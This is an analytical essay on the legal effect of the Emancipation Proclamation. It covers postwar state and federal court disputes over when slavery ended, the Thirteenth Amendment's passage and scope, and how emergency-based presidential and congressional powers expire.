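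Berlin (1997), in *Who Freed the Slaves?*, agrees with the Proclamation's critics that it freed only people who already had a right to freedom under the laws Congress passed in 1862. This is nearly right, but the Proclamation also covered the slaves of loyal owners, and the Confiscation Act did not. The Proclamation therefore added something even on the first day, though probably not much.

About 500,000 slaves had reached freedom behind Union lines by the end of the war, according to Prairie View A&M University. That figure includes people who escaped before 1863 and some who came from exempted areas. So at least 2.5 million of the people Lincoln had declared free were probably still beyond Union lines when the Confederacy collapsed, and far more people gained freedom through the Union army's victory than by escaping.

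State law freed most of the others. Maryland, Missouri and Tennessee, which abolished slavery during the war, had about 478,000 slaves in the 1860 census, though many had left before abolition. Kentucky and Delaware refused to abolish slavery. About 227,000 people had been slaves there in 1860, and those who had not escaped or enlisted had to wait for the Thirteenth Amendment.

Enlistment freed people both in the areas the Proclamation covered and in those it left out. Lincoln announced in the Proclamation that the armed forces would accept suitable freed men to garrison forts and crew ships. About 190,000 black men served, roughly 180,000 of them as soldiers in 163 army units. The 190,000 includes men from the North who had never been slaves and men from states Lincoln had left out, so it is not a count of people the Proclamation freed.

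*Litigating Emancipation* (Perrone, 2015) uses court records to tell the story of Marshall, a slave from Kentucky, one of the exempted states. Two men had hired him from his owner for 1864 for $150. He left in June to join the army, and they refused to pay. In December 1865, five days after the Amendment took effect, Kentucky's highest court made them pay for the whole year. The majority reasoned that Marshall had left by his own choice, so his owner was not to blame. They also declared that the government had acted unconstitutionally if it took slaves as soldiers without paying for them. One judge dissented, arguing that peacetime rules cannot limit a government at war.

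Historians disagree about how much credit slaves deserve for their emancipation. Berlin and his colleagues emphasized what slaves did to win their own freedom, and James McPherson objected that this view had become "a new orthodoxy". Slaves took great risks to reach Union lines, but this was possible only where such lines existed, and Texas had hardly any.

### The army's instructions and the order at Galveston

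Early in the war the army had no consistent policy on escaped slaves, so some officers sheltered them and others returned them to their owners. In March 1862 Congress forbade officers to return them. Lincoln went further in the Proclamation, ordering the executive government, including the army and navy, to "recognize and maintain" the freedom of everyone he had declared free. An officer could recognize a person's freedom once, at the edge of a camp, by treating that person as free, but maintaining it meant stopping others from taking it away, which required soldiers to stay. HuffPost reports that troops carried pocket-sized copies of the Proclamation and read it to slaves as they advanced. Lincoln set no end date for the order, but its effect depended on the officers who carried it out.

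Texas shows what happened where Union troops were largely absent. They occupied Galveston in the autumn of 1862, but the Confederates recaptured it on 1 January 1863, the day Lincoln signed the Proclamation. After that, the Union never held much more than parts of the coast, far from the eastern counties where most slaves lived. As the Union army advanced elsewhere, owners in other states forced perhaps 50,000 to 150,000 slaves to move to Texas to keep them out of its reach, according to Prairie View A&M University.

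Confederate forces west of the Mississippi surrendered at the end of May 1865. On 19 June, ten weeks after Lee's surrender in Virginia, General Gordon Granger issued General Order No. 3 at Galveston. He informed the people of Texas that all slaves were free "in accordance with a proclamation from the Executive of the United States", attributing their freedom to Lincoln's proclamation rather than to his own order. He added, as Lincoln had not, that former masters and former slaves now had equal personal and property rights, and that the relation between them had become that of employer and hired labourer. He advised the freed people to stay where they were and work for wages. Black Texans began to celebrate the date, now known as Juneteenth.

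Granger's order did not reach everyone at once. In a brief in the Texas Supreme Court's official report, *The Emancipation Proclamation Cases*, a lawyer in a later lawsuit wrote that slavery in Texas had continued undisturbed until the order and had generally stopped after it, with exceptions up to December. He represented people trying to collect debts for slaves, so he had a reason to date the end of slavery late. But his account fits other evidence, such as the sale of slaves in Texas after the war.

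### Debts for people who were now free

When the war ended, many white Southerners still owed money for slaves they had bought or hired. Some refused to pay, and their creditors sued. Perrone counts about 700 cases connected with slavery in the supreme courts of the Southern states between December 1865 and 1877. Perrone's later study, *The Contract Controversy* (2023), finds that at least 41 percent of the litigation involved a contract to sell or hire someone. In many of these cases, the court had to decide when slavery had ended.

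In one of the lawsuits, Henrietta Arnis of Mississippi had hired out three slaves, Ben, Charles and Eliza, for $700 to two Texans for the year 1865. The three stopped working in mid-June. The Texans then argued that Lincoln had freed them in 1863, so they owed Arnis nothing. Arnis denied that Lincoln had the power to free anyone, and added that if he did, the Texans had cheated Ben, Charles and Eliza. The jury gave her $466.66 plus interest, and the Texans appealed.

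Perrone finds that the courts had four plausible dates to choose from:

1. 1 January 1863, when Lincoln issued the Proclamation.
2. The day the Union army took control and could enforce it.
3. The day a state abolished slavery in its own constitution.
4. December 1865, when the Amendment took effect.

The fullest argument took place in the Texas Supreme Court, in *Hall v. Keese* (1868). The court combined two lawsuits over promises to pay made in January 1865, one for the price of a slave and the other for a year's hire of slave labor. The judges ruled for the creditors, three to two. None of them was defending the Confederacy; the Union army had installed the court, and Chief Justice Amos Morrill had fled Texas during the war because he opposed secession.

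Morrill thought the Proclamation could bind only people under the President's military command, because only Congress could make rules about captured property. He added that Congress had made those rules in the Confiscation Act, and that a President who freed the remaining slaves by decree would nullify the Act. On this view, the Proclamation falls into the third category of Jackson's later scheme, where a President acts against the will of Congress. Morrill concluded that slavery ended on 18 December 1865, and that until then an owner could sell a slave like any other property.

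Justice Livingston Lindsay agreed that the creditors should win but disagreed about the date. In his view, the Proclamation immediately freed all the slaves whom the Union army then controlled. It gave the rest "a solemn pledge of the nation", which the army fulfilled as it advanced. In Texas, that happened on 19 June 1865. Lindsay wrote that slavery was both established and destroyed by force. He also thought the June date would prevent countless further disputes.

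Justice Andrew Hamilton dissented, joined by Justice Caldwell. He conceded that slaves in Texas remained slaves in fact until the end of the war, though he is sometimes said to have held that they became free on 1 January 1863. He asked whether a court should enforce a bargain that the United States had publicly condemned before anyone made it. In his view, anyone who sold a slave in Texas after 1 January 1863 knew what the government intended and was betting on a Confederate victory. The seller had lost that bet, and Hamilton wrote "There let him rest", meaning that the court should not enforce the sale.

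Hamilton also had a good reply to the claim that the Proclamation could not be law until soldiers enforced it. During the war Congress taxed the rebel states, and no one doubted that the tax was valid law, even though the government could not collect it there without winning. Every federal right in the South depended on force in the same way. This shows that a law can exist before anyone can enforce it. It does not quite settle the case, because Congress plainly had the power to tax, whereas it was doubtful whether a President could take property his army had not captured.

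The majority in *Hall v. Keese* did not agree on 19 June. Morrill's opinion gave a date in December, Lindsay's gave 19 June, and the third judge, Latimer, agreed with both. Lindsay then wrote the Texas Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnston v. Davis* (1869), where he stated that *Hall* had settled on 19 June. He did the same a year later in *McDaniel v. White*. His date became Texas law partly because he wrote these later opinions.

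### Two Texas cases under each date

*Johnston v. Davis* concerned the hire of slaves from April 1863 to some time in June 1865. The man who had hired them said he owed nothing because Lincoln had abolished slavery in Texas before the hire began. The trial court agreed. Lindsay reversed the decision and sent the case back for trial.

The case shows how much depended on the choice between 1863 and 1865, but it doesn't help decide between June and December 1865. *Garrett v. Brooks* (1874) is more useful for that. Garrett sued Brooks on a note for $400, the price of a man named Miles. The note was dated 1 April 1865, but Brooks said they had signed it around 5 July. According to the court records that Perrone examined, Brooks said that he had told Garrett where Miles was, that Garrett then came to his house with a gun and pistols, and that he agreed to the price to calm Garrett down.

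The Texas Supreme Court's *Morris v. Ranney* (1873) supplies one more possible date. Justice Walker listed the candidates as 1 January 1863, 1 February 1865 and 19 June 1865. He associated the February date with the Amendment, although at that point Congress had only just sent it to the states. The results for the two contracts would have been as follows:

| If slavery in Texas ended on | Hire from April 1863 to June 1865 | Sale of Miles on 5 July 1865 |
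|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1863 | The workers were free throughout, so the owner had no slaves to hire out | Miles was free, so Garrett had nothing to sell |
| 1 February 1865 | The owner can claim for about 22 months | Miles was free, so Garrett had nothing to sell |
| 19 June 1865 | The owner can claim for all or nearly all of the period (the court's view) | Miles was free, so Garrett had nothing to sell (the court's view) |
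| 18 December 1865 | The owner can claim for the whole period | Miles was a slave, so Brooks owes $400 |

Garrett's lawyers argued for December. Justice Devine, who had been a judge under the Confederacy, admitted they were right "if we limit our consideration to what was the written law". But he said the court also had to consider "the law of force". The army had already struck down the state's slave laws, so Garrett's title to Miles was worth no more than if Miles had died. Devine thought the Proclamation had no force in Texas until federal troops enforced it. This was a large concession from a court upholding emancipation, because it meant that the freedom of people freed in Texas between June and December 1865 rested on military power and not on any written law he named.

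Miles plays little part in the case. He said he left Brooks in the spring of 1866 because Brooks shot at him, but the court ruled this irrelevant.

Walker had come closer to asking what the workers were owed. In *Morris v. Ranney* he refused to choose a date of emancipation. He reasoned that whoever had hired the workers had to pay for their work, whether they were slaves or free. But if they had been free at the time, the former owner might have to hold the money as a trustee for them. He left that question open, hoping that "these difficult and troublesome matters" would soon stop coming to court. His was the only approach in these cases under which an early date of emancipation would have brought the freed people money.

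### Other states

Most courts in the former Confederacy also tied freedom to the army's advance, though in different ways. North Carolina's supreme court set no single date. Meredith Watson had bought a boy in September 1864 for $2,000, half of it on credit, and refused to pay the rest, arguing that Lincoln had already freed the boy. In 1869 the court made Watson pay. Chief Justice Pearson wrote that the Proclamation freed slaves one by one, as each came under the control of Union forces. He accepted that everyone still enslaved in the state became free when General John Schofield took control of all of it in April 1865, but he did not accept that a general could make slavery itself unlawful. During the war, Whiting had also distinguished between freeing slaves and abolishing slavery.

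Virginia adopted much the same rule in 1872, in a case about slaves whom a court-appointed officer had sold in 1863 to pay a dead man's debts. Justice Staples wrote that an invader's authority "extends no further than his possession", so the sale, made behind Confederate lines, had been lawful.

Tennessee's court did not need to consider the Proclamation, because Lincoln had left the state out. It dated the end of slavery to 22 February 1865, when the state amended its constitution, and ruled that whoever owned a slave on that day had to bear the loss. In Kentucky slavery remained lawful until December 1865, and people kept trading in slaves almost to the end. On 10 November Whitmer bought a slave named Martin for $225. Another Kentucky buyer had paid $1,600 for a slave in 1858, so Whitmer's price probably reflected a general expectation that slavery would soon end. The Kentucky court remarked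 that no one could have bought a slave then without knowing how insecure the purchase was, and held Whitmer to the bargain.

Louisiana's supreme court, by contrast, refused in 1867 to enforce a debt from 1860 for slaves, although nobody disputed that the sale had been legal. Justice James Taliaferro held that the abolition of slavery had also destroyed the laws that courts would need to enforce such debts. Perrone reads the decision as voiding every slave contract as of 1 January 1863. Other courts rejected this approach because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and the US Supreme Court eventually did too.

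These decisions are weaker evidence about the Proclamation than they may seem. The judges were mostly protecting creditors, and the later they dated the end of slavery, the more debts they could enforce. No one in these cases asked a court to return a freed person to slavery. The Arkansas court said that no one questioned whether the state's slaves were free, only which act had freed them.

That question mattered in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Jacoway, admx., v. Denton* (1869). In October 1860 Benjamin Jacoway had promised $4,500 for three boys, whom the seller guaranteed to be slaves for life. Jacoway's estate argued that the state's new constitution, or else the Amendment, had freed the boys and so broken the guarantee. Justice Gregg replied that a buyer takes the risk of what a government later does, and the estate had to pay $7,912 including interest. He also rejected the estate's account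 of how the boys became free. The Proclamation was "certainly valid" as far as federal forces could carry it out, he wrote, and when the Confederate armies laid down their weapons, everyone still enslaved in the rebel states became free at once.

On this view, the freed people of Arkansas did not owe their freedom to the Amendment. Lindsay had written the same about Texas, where he thought the Amendment only declared what the army had already done. Morrill, on the same court, thought that without the Amendment most of the freed people would still have been slaves in law. Slavery had existed under state law, and Gregg thought the Amendment was useful because it took away the states' power to bring it back.

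## Whether the Proclamation could be withdrawn, and what the Thirteenth Amendment settled

Justice Gregg was worried about what the states might do, but in the summer of 1863 the more urgent question was whether Lincoln would take emancipation back himself, because some Northerners who supported the war wanted him to. Lincoln answered in his *Letter to James C. Conkling* that if the Proclamation was not valid as law, "it needs no retraction", and if it was valid, nobody could retract it "any more than the dead can be brought to life".

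He was claiming that emancipation was a completed act, with full legal effect as soon as the President performed it, like a delivered pardon. On this view, a woman whom Lincoln freed on 1 January 1863 was a free person on 2 January. Cancelling the Proclamation would not have returned her to her owner, because her freedom no longer depended on the document staying in force. To put her back in slavery, a President would have had to enslave a free person, which nobody thought Presidents could do.

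The argument works if Lincoln freed everyone at once. But the Proclamation could also have taken effect for some people before others, which is roughly what most Southern courts decided after the war when they tied freedom to the army's arrival. In that case, a man on a plantation in inland Texas had only a promise in 1863. Lincoln told Conkling that the promise, "being made, must be kept", but a later President could have broken it.

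The Proclamation also ordered the army and navy to "recognize and maintain" the freedom of the people Lincoln had declared free. This was a continuing rule, which works only while officials keep applying it. A later commander in chief could have cancelled it as easily as any other military order. On Lincoln's theory, the freed people would still have been legally free, but soldiers would no longer have had orders to protect them.

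Lincoln seems to have understood this. In his *Annual Message to Congress* of December 1863, he promised not to "retract or modify" the Proclamation, and not to return to slavery anyone whom it had freed, "while I remain in my present position". He would not have needed to promise this if a retraction were as impossible as raising the dead, and the promise covered only his own time in office. He also offered pardons to Confederates who swore to support the wartime measures on slavery, and wrote that abandoning those measures would be "a cruel and an astounding breach of faith". But he conceded that Congress or the Supreme Court could later change that part of the oath.

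### The "King's cure"

On 1 February 1865, the day after the House approved the Amendment, a crowd came to congratulate Lincoln. The *New York Tribune* recorded his reply, which survives as *Remarks in Response to a Serenade*. He said the Proclamation "falls far short" of what the Amendment would be once the states had ratified it. He called the Amendment "a King's cure for all the evils" and named three of them.

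First, someone might question whether the Proclamation was legally valid. No court had yet ruled on that, and Lincoln had been defending its validity for two years. Dueholm thinks Lincoln's wording ("a question might be raised") shows a careful lawyer acknowledging a doubt he did not share, which is plausible.

Lincoln also worried that the Proclamation might have helped only the people who came into Union lines. When he spoke, the Confederacy still held much of the South, and most of the people he had declared free were probably still there.

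He also feared that the Proclamation would have no effect on children born later. Dueholm agrees that it probably didn't free them, because Lincoln's act was complete on the day he issued it. But under the slave states' own law a child took the mother's status, so if a woman became free on 1 January 1863, her child born in 1864 was free too. The only children left out were those whose mothers were still slaves when they were born. If slaves in Texas became free only when General Granger arrived in June 1865, a baby born there in 1864 was born a slave, and was not among the people "held as slaves" when Lincoln signed. The children's status therefore depended mostly on when their mothers became free, though it could have become a serious problem if a court had fixed a late date and read the Proclamation strictly.

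Lincoln could have added that the Proclamation left out Tennessee, the loyal slave states and parts of two other states. The historian James McPherson, whom Dueholm cites, adds that freeing every slave in a state does not abolish slavery there. Whiting had made much the same point in defending the Proclamation, which he compared to taking every horse in Massachusetts. With Georgia's slave laws still in force, a Georgia planter could in principle have bought new slaves in Kentucky and brought them home.

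### If Lincoln had lost in 1864

For part of 1864 Lincoln expected to lose the presidency. On 23 August he had his cabinet sign, without reading it, a memorandum saying that his defeat was "exceedingly probable". Grant was stuck outside Petersburg and the casualties were appalling. Dueholm believes Lincoln would almost certainly have lost if the country had voted before Atlanta fell in early September.

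Lincoln's opponent was George McClellan, a general he had removed from command. The Democratic platform called for an end to the fighting and a peace based on the Union. McClellan insisted on reunion before peace, but he wrote when he accepted the nomination that the Union was his only condition. He did not ask the South to accept emancipation. Dueholm thinks there was a "real possibility" that McClellan would have tried to abandon the Proclamation even if he won the war.

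If McClellan had won the 1864 election, he would have taken office on 4 March 1865. He could have cancelled the order to the army at once and told the government's lawyers to stop defending the Proclamation. He could also have offered the Confederate states a peace in which the courts, or the states themselves, decided the status of everyone the army had not yet reached. This offer would have done the most damage, since it might have stopped the advance that was freeing people.

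He would have had more trouble with people already behind Union lines, because many of them had a statute to rely on. The Confiscation Act of 1862 declared that rebels' slaves who came under the army's control were "forever free of their servitude", as Chambers notes. Another act Lincoln signed the same day freed rebels' slaves who served the Union forces, along with their mothers, wives and children if rebels owned them too. A President could not repeal either act by himself.

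Lincoln acted as if he saw the same danger. In August 1864 he asked Frederick Douglass, the most prominent black abolitionist, to help bring more slaves into Union lines while there was still time. This is hard to reconcile with the Conkling letter. If the people on those plantations had been irrevocably free since January 1863, it would have mattered less, legally, which side of the lines they were on when a new President took over. They would still have needed protection from their owners, but so would anyone whose legal rights the government had stopped enforcing.

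Dueholm adds that fear of defeat led Lincoln to push the Amendment in Congress. The dates don't fit this very well. The House voted the Amendment down on 15 June, two months before the gloomy memorandum, and the Republicans had already endorsed an abolition amendment in their platform in early June. Lincoln probably wanted it whether or not he expected to win.

Lincoln won 212 electoral votes to McClellan's 21. A month later he repeated his promise not to retract the Proclamation and threatened to leave office rather than re-enslave the people he had freed. In the *Annual Message to Congress (1864)*, as published by Teaching American History, he wrote that if the people should ever make re-enslaving them an executive duty, "another, and not I, must be their instrument to perform it". He was also admitting that the people might find a lawful way to impose that duty. A little earlier in the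 message he had warned that the President's power would be "greatly diminished by the cessation of actual war".

### What Lincoln and Seward told the Confederates

On 3 February 1865, two days after the "King's cure" speech, Lincoln and Seward met three Confederate commissioners on a steamboat at Hampton Roads, Virginia, to see whether the war could end by agreement, and Lincoln discussed the Proclamation's future with them. The commissioners were Confederate Vice President Alexander Stephens, Senator Robert Hunter, and John Campbell, who had been a Supreme Court justice until the war and had sided with the majority in the Dred Scott case.

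Campbell's *Reminiscences and Documents Relating to the Civil War During the Year 1865* includes a memorandum that he wrote soon after the meeting and showed to his two colleagues, who did not object to it. According to the memorandum, Lincoln said that opinions differed on the Proclamation. Some people thought it had no effect, some that it took effect only where the army had been, and others that it took effect everywhere he had named. Lincoln said that the courts would decide when cases arose, and that he could not modify any part of the Proclamation.

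Stephens's published account, which Conroy's *The Hampton Roads Peace Conference* follows, adds that Lincoln gave his own opinion that the Proclamation had freed only the slaves in places under Union occupation. Campbell doesn't mention this, although a lawyer asking about exactly this point would presumably have noticed it. He also wrote within days or weeks of the conference, whereas Stephens published in 1870. Campbell's version seems more reliable, and it matches what Lincoln had just told the crowd in Washington.

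Then Seward showed the commissioners the Amendment, which they had not yet heard about. Campbell asked what significance he attached to it. Seward replied, "Not a great deal," explaining that the Southern states could return to the Union and help to defeat it. He also described it as a product of wartime passion that the country would probably abandon once peace came. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Hampton Roads Conference* reports that he suggested it might even be withdrawn.

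Seward's arithmetic was right. With 36 states in the Union, 27 had to ratify, so any ten could block the Amendment, and eleven had joined the Confederacy. But it is hard to believe he meant it. Campbell himself records newspaper reports that Seward had asked members on the House floor to vote for the Amendment, and says that Seward then got Maryland's legislature to ratify it. Conroy reads the remark as bait, meant to persuade the Confederates that if they stopped fighting immediately, they might save in the courts and legislatures what they were about to lose in battle.

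If it was bait, Lincoln soon sought the opposite result. On 5 February he showed his cabinet a plan to pay the slave states $400 million, half if the fighting stopped by 1 April and the rest if enough states ratified the Amendment by 1 July. Every member present opposed the plan, and he dropped it. The plan suggests that Lincoln was willing to be generous with money and vague about the Proclamation, but not to let the Amendment fail.

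### Whether the Proclamation relied on an amendment

In a strict legal sense, Lincoln did not issue the Proclamation in reliance on a constitutional amendment, since he did not mention one in it. He also could not have counted on one, because the states had not ratified an amendment since 1804, and the most recent one Congress had sent them, the Corwin Amendment, was meant to protect slavery.

Yet he had already thought about securing emancipation in the Constitution. In his *Annual Message to Congress* of 1 December 1862, a month before the Proclamation, he proposed three amendments. The first would have offered federal bonds to any state that abolished slavery before 1900. Under the second, all slaves who had "enjoyed actual freedom by the chances of the war" would have been "forever free", and owners who had stayed loyal would have been paid. The third would have let Congress pay for black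 Americans who agreed to go to settle abroad.

The second article is the closest thing to a constitutional guarantee for wartime emancipation that anyone in power had suggested by then, but it was much narrower than the Proclamation. It would not have covered a slave who was still working in an Alabama cotton field when the war ended, because she had not enjoyed actual freedom. The Proclamation, which Lincoln issued a month after proposing the article, declared her free. Under the first article, a state that took the bonds and later brought slavery back would have to return the money with interest. Lincoln was assuming that a state which abolished slavery by its own law could later restore it, and repayment was the strongest deterrent he proposed.

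Congress adopted none of the three, so Lincoln issued the Proclamation in January 1863 without the constitutional protection he had just asked for. The Thirteenth Amendment later supplied that protection, but it was a different and far more sweeping measure. When Lincoln signed the Proclamation, its validity depended on the war power alone. If the war power did not authorize it, an amendment two years later could not make it valid for the years in between.

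### How the Amendment passed

The Senate approved the Amendment by 38 votes to 6 in April 1864. In June the House voted 93 to 65 in favour, 13 short of two-thirds. In December Lincoln used his *Annual Message to Congress* to ask the same members to vote again. He argued that the next Congress would almost certainly pass the Amendment if this one didn't, so its passage was "only a question of time" and might as well come sooner. He did not claim that the intervening election obliged anyone to change his mind.

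Waiting would have been riskier than Lincoln made it sound. Unless he called a special session, the new Congress would not meet until December 1865. By then he was dead, the war had been over for months, and Johnson was trying to restore the Southern states to the Union as fast as he could.

On 31 January, as the House prepared to vote on the Amendment, a rumour spread that Confederate peace envoys were on their way to Washington. According to Conroy, hardly any Democrats would have voted to ban slavery if they had thought the Confederates were considering reunion. The Amendment's manager in the House asked Lincoln to deny the rumour. Lincoln replied that as far as he knew there were no peace commissioners in the city "or likely to be in it". This was literally true, since the envoys were crossing Grant's lines and Lincoln was sending Seward to meet them at Fort Monroe instead.

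The House then passed the Amendment by 119 to 56, two votes more than it needed. Campbell noted that some former opponents had changed sides and others had stayed away. The absences lowered the number of votes needed, because the two-thirds rule applies only to members who vote.

Illinois ratified within a day. Delaware, Kentucky and New Jersey, the three states McClellan had carried, rejected the Amendment in the following weeks. With three loyal states against it, refusals by only seven of the eleven Confederate states would have blocked it. Eight of them ratified in time, four under Unionist governments formed while Lincoln was alive and four under governments Johnson had set up. Without the Confederacy's military defeat, Seward's prediction at Hampton Roads might well have come true.

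Once ratified, the Amendment could be undone only with the votes of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. The ten-state veto that Seward had used to tempt the Confederates could now block any attempt to restore slavery. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means placing a rule where it is harder to undo than it was to make, though this Amendment had also been hard to make.

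### What its two sections added

Section 1 of the Thirteenth Amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States". It is not limited to particular states and does not mention rebellion or the war, so it covered Kentucky as fully as Georgia and did not expire when the war ended. It also abolished slavery as a legal institution, which the Proclamation had not done. After December 1865 a state could keep its slave code on the books, but no one could be legally held as a slave under it, regardless of where they came from or when they were born.

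The words "involuntary servitude" go further than slavery, since they also cover forced labour by people whom nobody claims to own. But section 1 exempts punishment after conviction for a crime. Southern states used this exemption heavily, convicting freed people of petty offences and leasing them to private employers, and the Amendment's text gave the prisoners little basis for a legal challenge.

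Section 2 gives Congress power to enforce the ban by "appropriate legislation". Before the war, almost everyone had agreed that Congress could not interfere with slavery in a state. Some Southern politicians immediately saw this new power as a threat. South Carolina's leaders were willing to give up slavery but feared that section 2 would let Congress legislate about the rights of black people. Seward assured them that the section restrained Congress more than it empowered it, and South Carolina ratified with a declaration to that effect.

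Congress disagreed, and in April 1866 it relied on section 2 of the Thirteenth Amendment to pass a Civil Rights Act over Johnson's veto. The Act gave black citizens the same rights as white citizens to make contracts, own property and testify in court. Lincoln's Proclamation had committed the army to maintaining people's freedom. Section 2 gave that job to Congress as well, in peacetime and with no end date.

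### What the Supreme Court made of the Proclamation

After the war the Supreme Court twice described the Proclamation's legal standing without ruling on it. *Texas v. White* (1869) concerned government bonds that Texas had sold during the war. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had asked Lincoln in 1863 to extend the Proclamation to the exempted areas, wrote the opinion. He said that whatever questions might be raised about the Proclamation's effect under the Constitution, its practical result, together with the acts of Congress, was bound to be complete emancipation. Slaves became free wherever Union forces took control, he wrote, and in the rebel states the Thirteenth Amendment "confirmed, rather than ordained" their freedom.

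Chase said that the Proclamation had worked but was careful not to say that it had been lawful. His account agrees with the Southern courts that tied freedom to the army's arrival, but not really with Lincoln's claim that the Proclamation was complete when he issued it.

Four years later the Court decided the *Slaughter-House Cases*, in which New Orleans butchers claimed that a state monopoly violated their rights under the new amendments. Justice Samuel Miller, whom Lincoln had appointed, wrote that slavery had perished in the war, and that for much of the rebel territory the Proclamation had expressed an accomplished fact. He added that the victors put emancipation in the Constitution because they were unwilling to let it rest on the outcome of the war or on a President's proclamation, both of which "might have been questioned in after times".

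Miller's explanation is close to what Lincoln told the crowd in 1865. Neither passage settled a point of law, since the Court could decide cases about bonds and butchers without determining who had freed the slaves. But the passages show that two justices sympathetic to emancipation chose not to call the Proclamation valid, even when doing so no longer carried any risk.

The Court did have to decide how the Amendment affected old slave contracts. On 28 March 1861 Young Nicholson of Arkansas promised Henry Osborn $1,300 for a man named Albert, who was about 23, and Osborn guaranteed that Albert was "a slave for life". Osborn later sued for the money. The federal Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled against him in *Osborn v. Nicholson* (1870). Judge Caldwell reasoned that slavery was contrary to natural right and had existed only because state laws allowed it. He held that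 the right to sue for the price of a slave depended on those laws too, so the Amendment had ended both. He argued that no American court would help a foreign slave trader collect a debt, and he saw no reason to treat a domestic one better.

The Supreme Court reversed him in 1872. Justice Noah Swayne, another Lincoln appointee, held that the contract had been valid when the two men made it and that nothing in the Amendment cancelled debts of this kind. He treated Albert's emancipation as a loss to the man who owned him at the time, like any other loss to a buyer after a sale. Whatever the judges thought of slavery, Swayne wrote of the debt, they had "no choice but to give it effect". Only Chase dissented. The Amendment had ended Albert's slavery permanently, but Nicholson still owed $1,300 for him.

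### Whether slavery would have ended without the Amendment

Dueholm thinks the Amendment was not strictly necessary and that slavery would have ended without it. He argues that nearly all the slaves in the Confederate states were legally free by the end of the war, and that the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. A state that tried to re-enslave them would therefore have lost in the Supreme Court, where five justices were Lincoln appointees and two more had sided with Lincoln in the Prize Cases. If Johnson had refused to enforce the ruling, Dueholm thinks Congress would have removed him.

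The states could not have acquired new slaves either. Importing them had been illegal since 1808. Six states had abolished slavery during the war, leaving only Kentucky, Delaware and a small part of Virginia as possible suppliers, and Congress could have prohibited sales across state lines. The South was also bankrupt and its workers were scattered. Dueholm concedes that some children born later might have remained slaves, but he doubts that a Southern economy could have combined slave and free labour, and thinks their parents would have done everything possible to free them.

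The first part of this is persuasive. By the summer of 1865 the army controlled the whole South, so even a court that dated freedom from the army's arrival would have had to treat almost everyone enslaved there as free. Georgia's 1865 constitution abolished slavery on the ground that the federal government had proclaimed emancipation as a war measure and had carried it into full practical effect. But the same clause reserved the owners' right to ask for compensation, so Georgia's politicians evidently thought compensation was still an open question.

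The politics are much less certain. Dueholm relies on a Republican Congress with enough votes to override Johnson, but that Congress owed part of its strength to Southern behaviour in 1865 and 1866, and to its own refusal to seat Southern members. Emancipation also meant that formerly enslaved people would be counted in full, rather than as three-fifths, in apportioning House seats. Once the Southern states returned, they would have had more power in Washington than before the war, and no amendment to stop them from using it. The Senate tried to remove Johnson in 1868 and fell one vote short.

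Lincoln's appointees were not entirely predictable. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Court ruled that the government could not try a civilian in Indiana before a military commission while the ordinary courts were open. David Davis, a close friend of Lincoln, wrote the main opinion. A former owner's lawyer would have quoted its strict view of military power away from the battlefield, but the Court might still have upheld the Proclamation, since freeing an enemy's slaves differs from trying a citizen.

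Dueholm's economic point is the weakest. Maryland had almost as many free black people as slaves in 1860, so slave and free labour had existed side by side there for decades. Slavery lasted in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888, in both cases alongside large free black populations. Kentucky and Delaware might also have kept slavery for longer than he expects, since Delaware did not ratify the Amendment until 1901 and Kentucky did not until 1976.

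The main danger was probably laws that forced black people to work without formally making them slaves, rather than open re-enslavement. In November 1865, before the Amendment took effect, Mississippi passed laws that required black workers to show proof of employment each year. The laws allowed sheriffs to arrest workers who left before their contracts ended, and to hire out anyone who could not pay a fine for vagrancy. A federal lawyer relying on the Proclamation alone would have had to argue that these people were no longer free, and the Proclamation did not define what their freedom included.

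The Amendment gave lawyers a better basis than the Proclamation for challenging forced labour, though it took them a long time to use it. In 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a black farm worker in Alabama, signed on for a year at $12 a month, took a $15 advance and left after about a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying the advance as evidence of fraud, and a court sentenced him to hard labour. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down the law for imposing involuntary servitude.

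## How presidential orders end

The states put emancipation beyond the reach of later Presidents by ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment. Few presidential measures get similar protection. Most last until the emergency or statute supporting them ends (expiry), or until a President cancels them (revocation). A completed act, such as a delivered pardon, can neither expire nor be revoked, but people often disagree about whether an act is complete.

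### When the emergency is over

Lincoln's defenders accepted that his war powers would end with the war, but they did not settle who would decide when the war had ended. Much of the later law on that question comes from rent disputes.

In 1919 Washington was still crowded with people who had come to work for the wartime government, and Congress set up a commission to control rents there. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), reasoning that rent control was justified as a temporary measure even if it might not be as a permanent one. Congress extended the law twice, and in May 1922 it declared that the emergency still existed. That August the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the owners sued.

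In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a law depending on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases", even if it was valid when Congress passed it. He wrote that courts should respect what Congress declares about present facts unless it is obviously mistaken, but that a declaration about the future was "no more than prophecy". Holmes noted that the government now employed fewer people in Washington and that builders had reportedly been busy. On those facts, he wrote, the Court would have had to say that the law was no longer in operation in 1924. But the case was about rents in 1922, so the Court sent it back for a lower court to find out what conditions had been like then. Justice Louis Brandeis thought the Court should have avoided the question, because the rent commission had never notified the new owners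 and its order was therefore void against them.

A week after the decision, Congress was considering an amendment to declare that the emergency still existed and extend the law to May 1926 (Congressional Record, 1924). Congress can therefore keep declaring an emergency for as long as it likes, but a court may still examine whether one exists.

The Court was more willing to let wartime powers continue after the Second World War. President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946, and six months later Congress passed a new rent law. The day after it took effect, a landlord in Cleveland demanded increases of 40 and 60 percent. A federal judge ruled that the power to control rents had ended with Truman's proclamation, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co* (1948). Justice William Douglas reasoned that the war had helped to cause the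 housing shortage, so Congress could use the war power to deal with it. Home building had fallen from 715,000 homes in 1941 to 169,000 in 1944, and then nearly 12 million veterans had come home within two years. Douglas admitted that there had to be a limit, because the effects of a modern war last for years and a power to treat all of them might "swallow up all other powers of Congress".

Justice Jackson, who wrote his steel seizure opinion four years later, agreed reluctantly because American armies were still abroad and there was no peace treaty. He called the war power the "most dangerous one to free government" and said he would not let the government prolong it just by keeping a war legally alive after it had ended. If war powers lasted as long as the consequences of war, he wrote, they would be "as permanent as the war debts".

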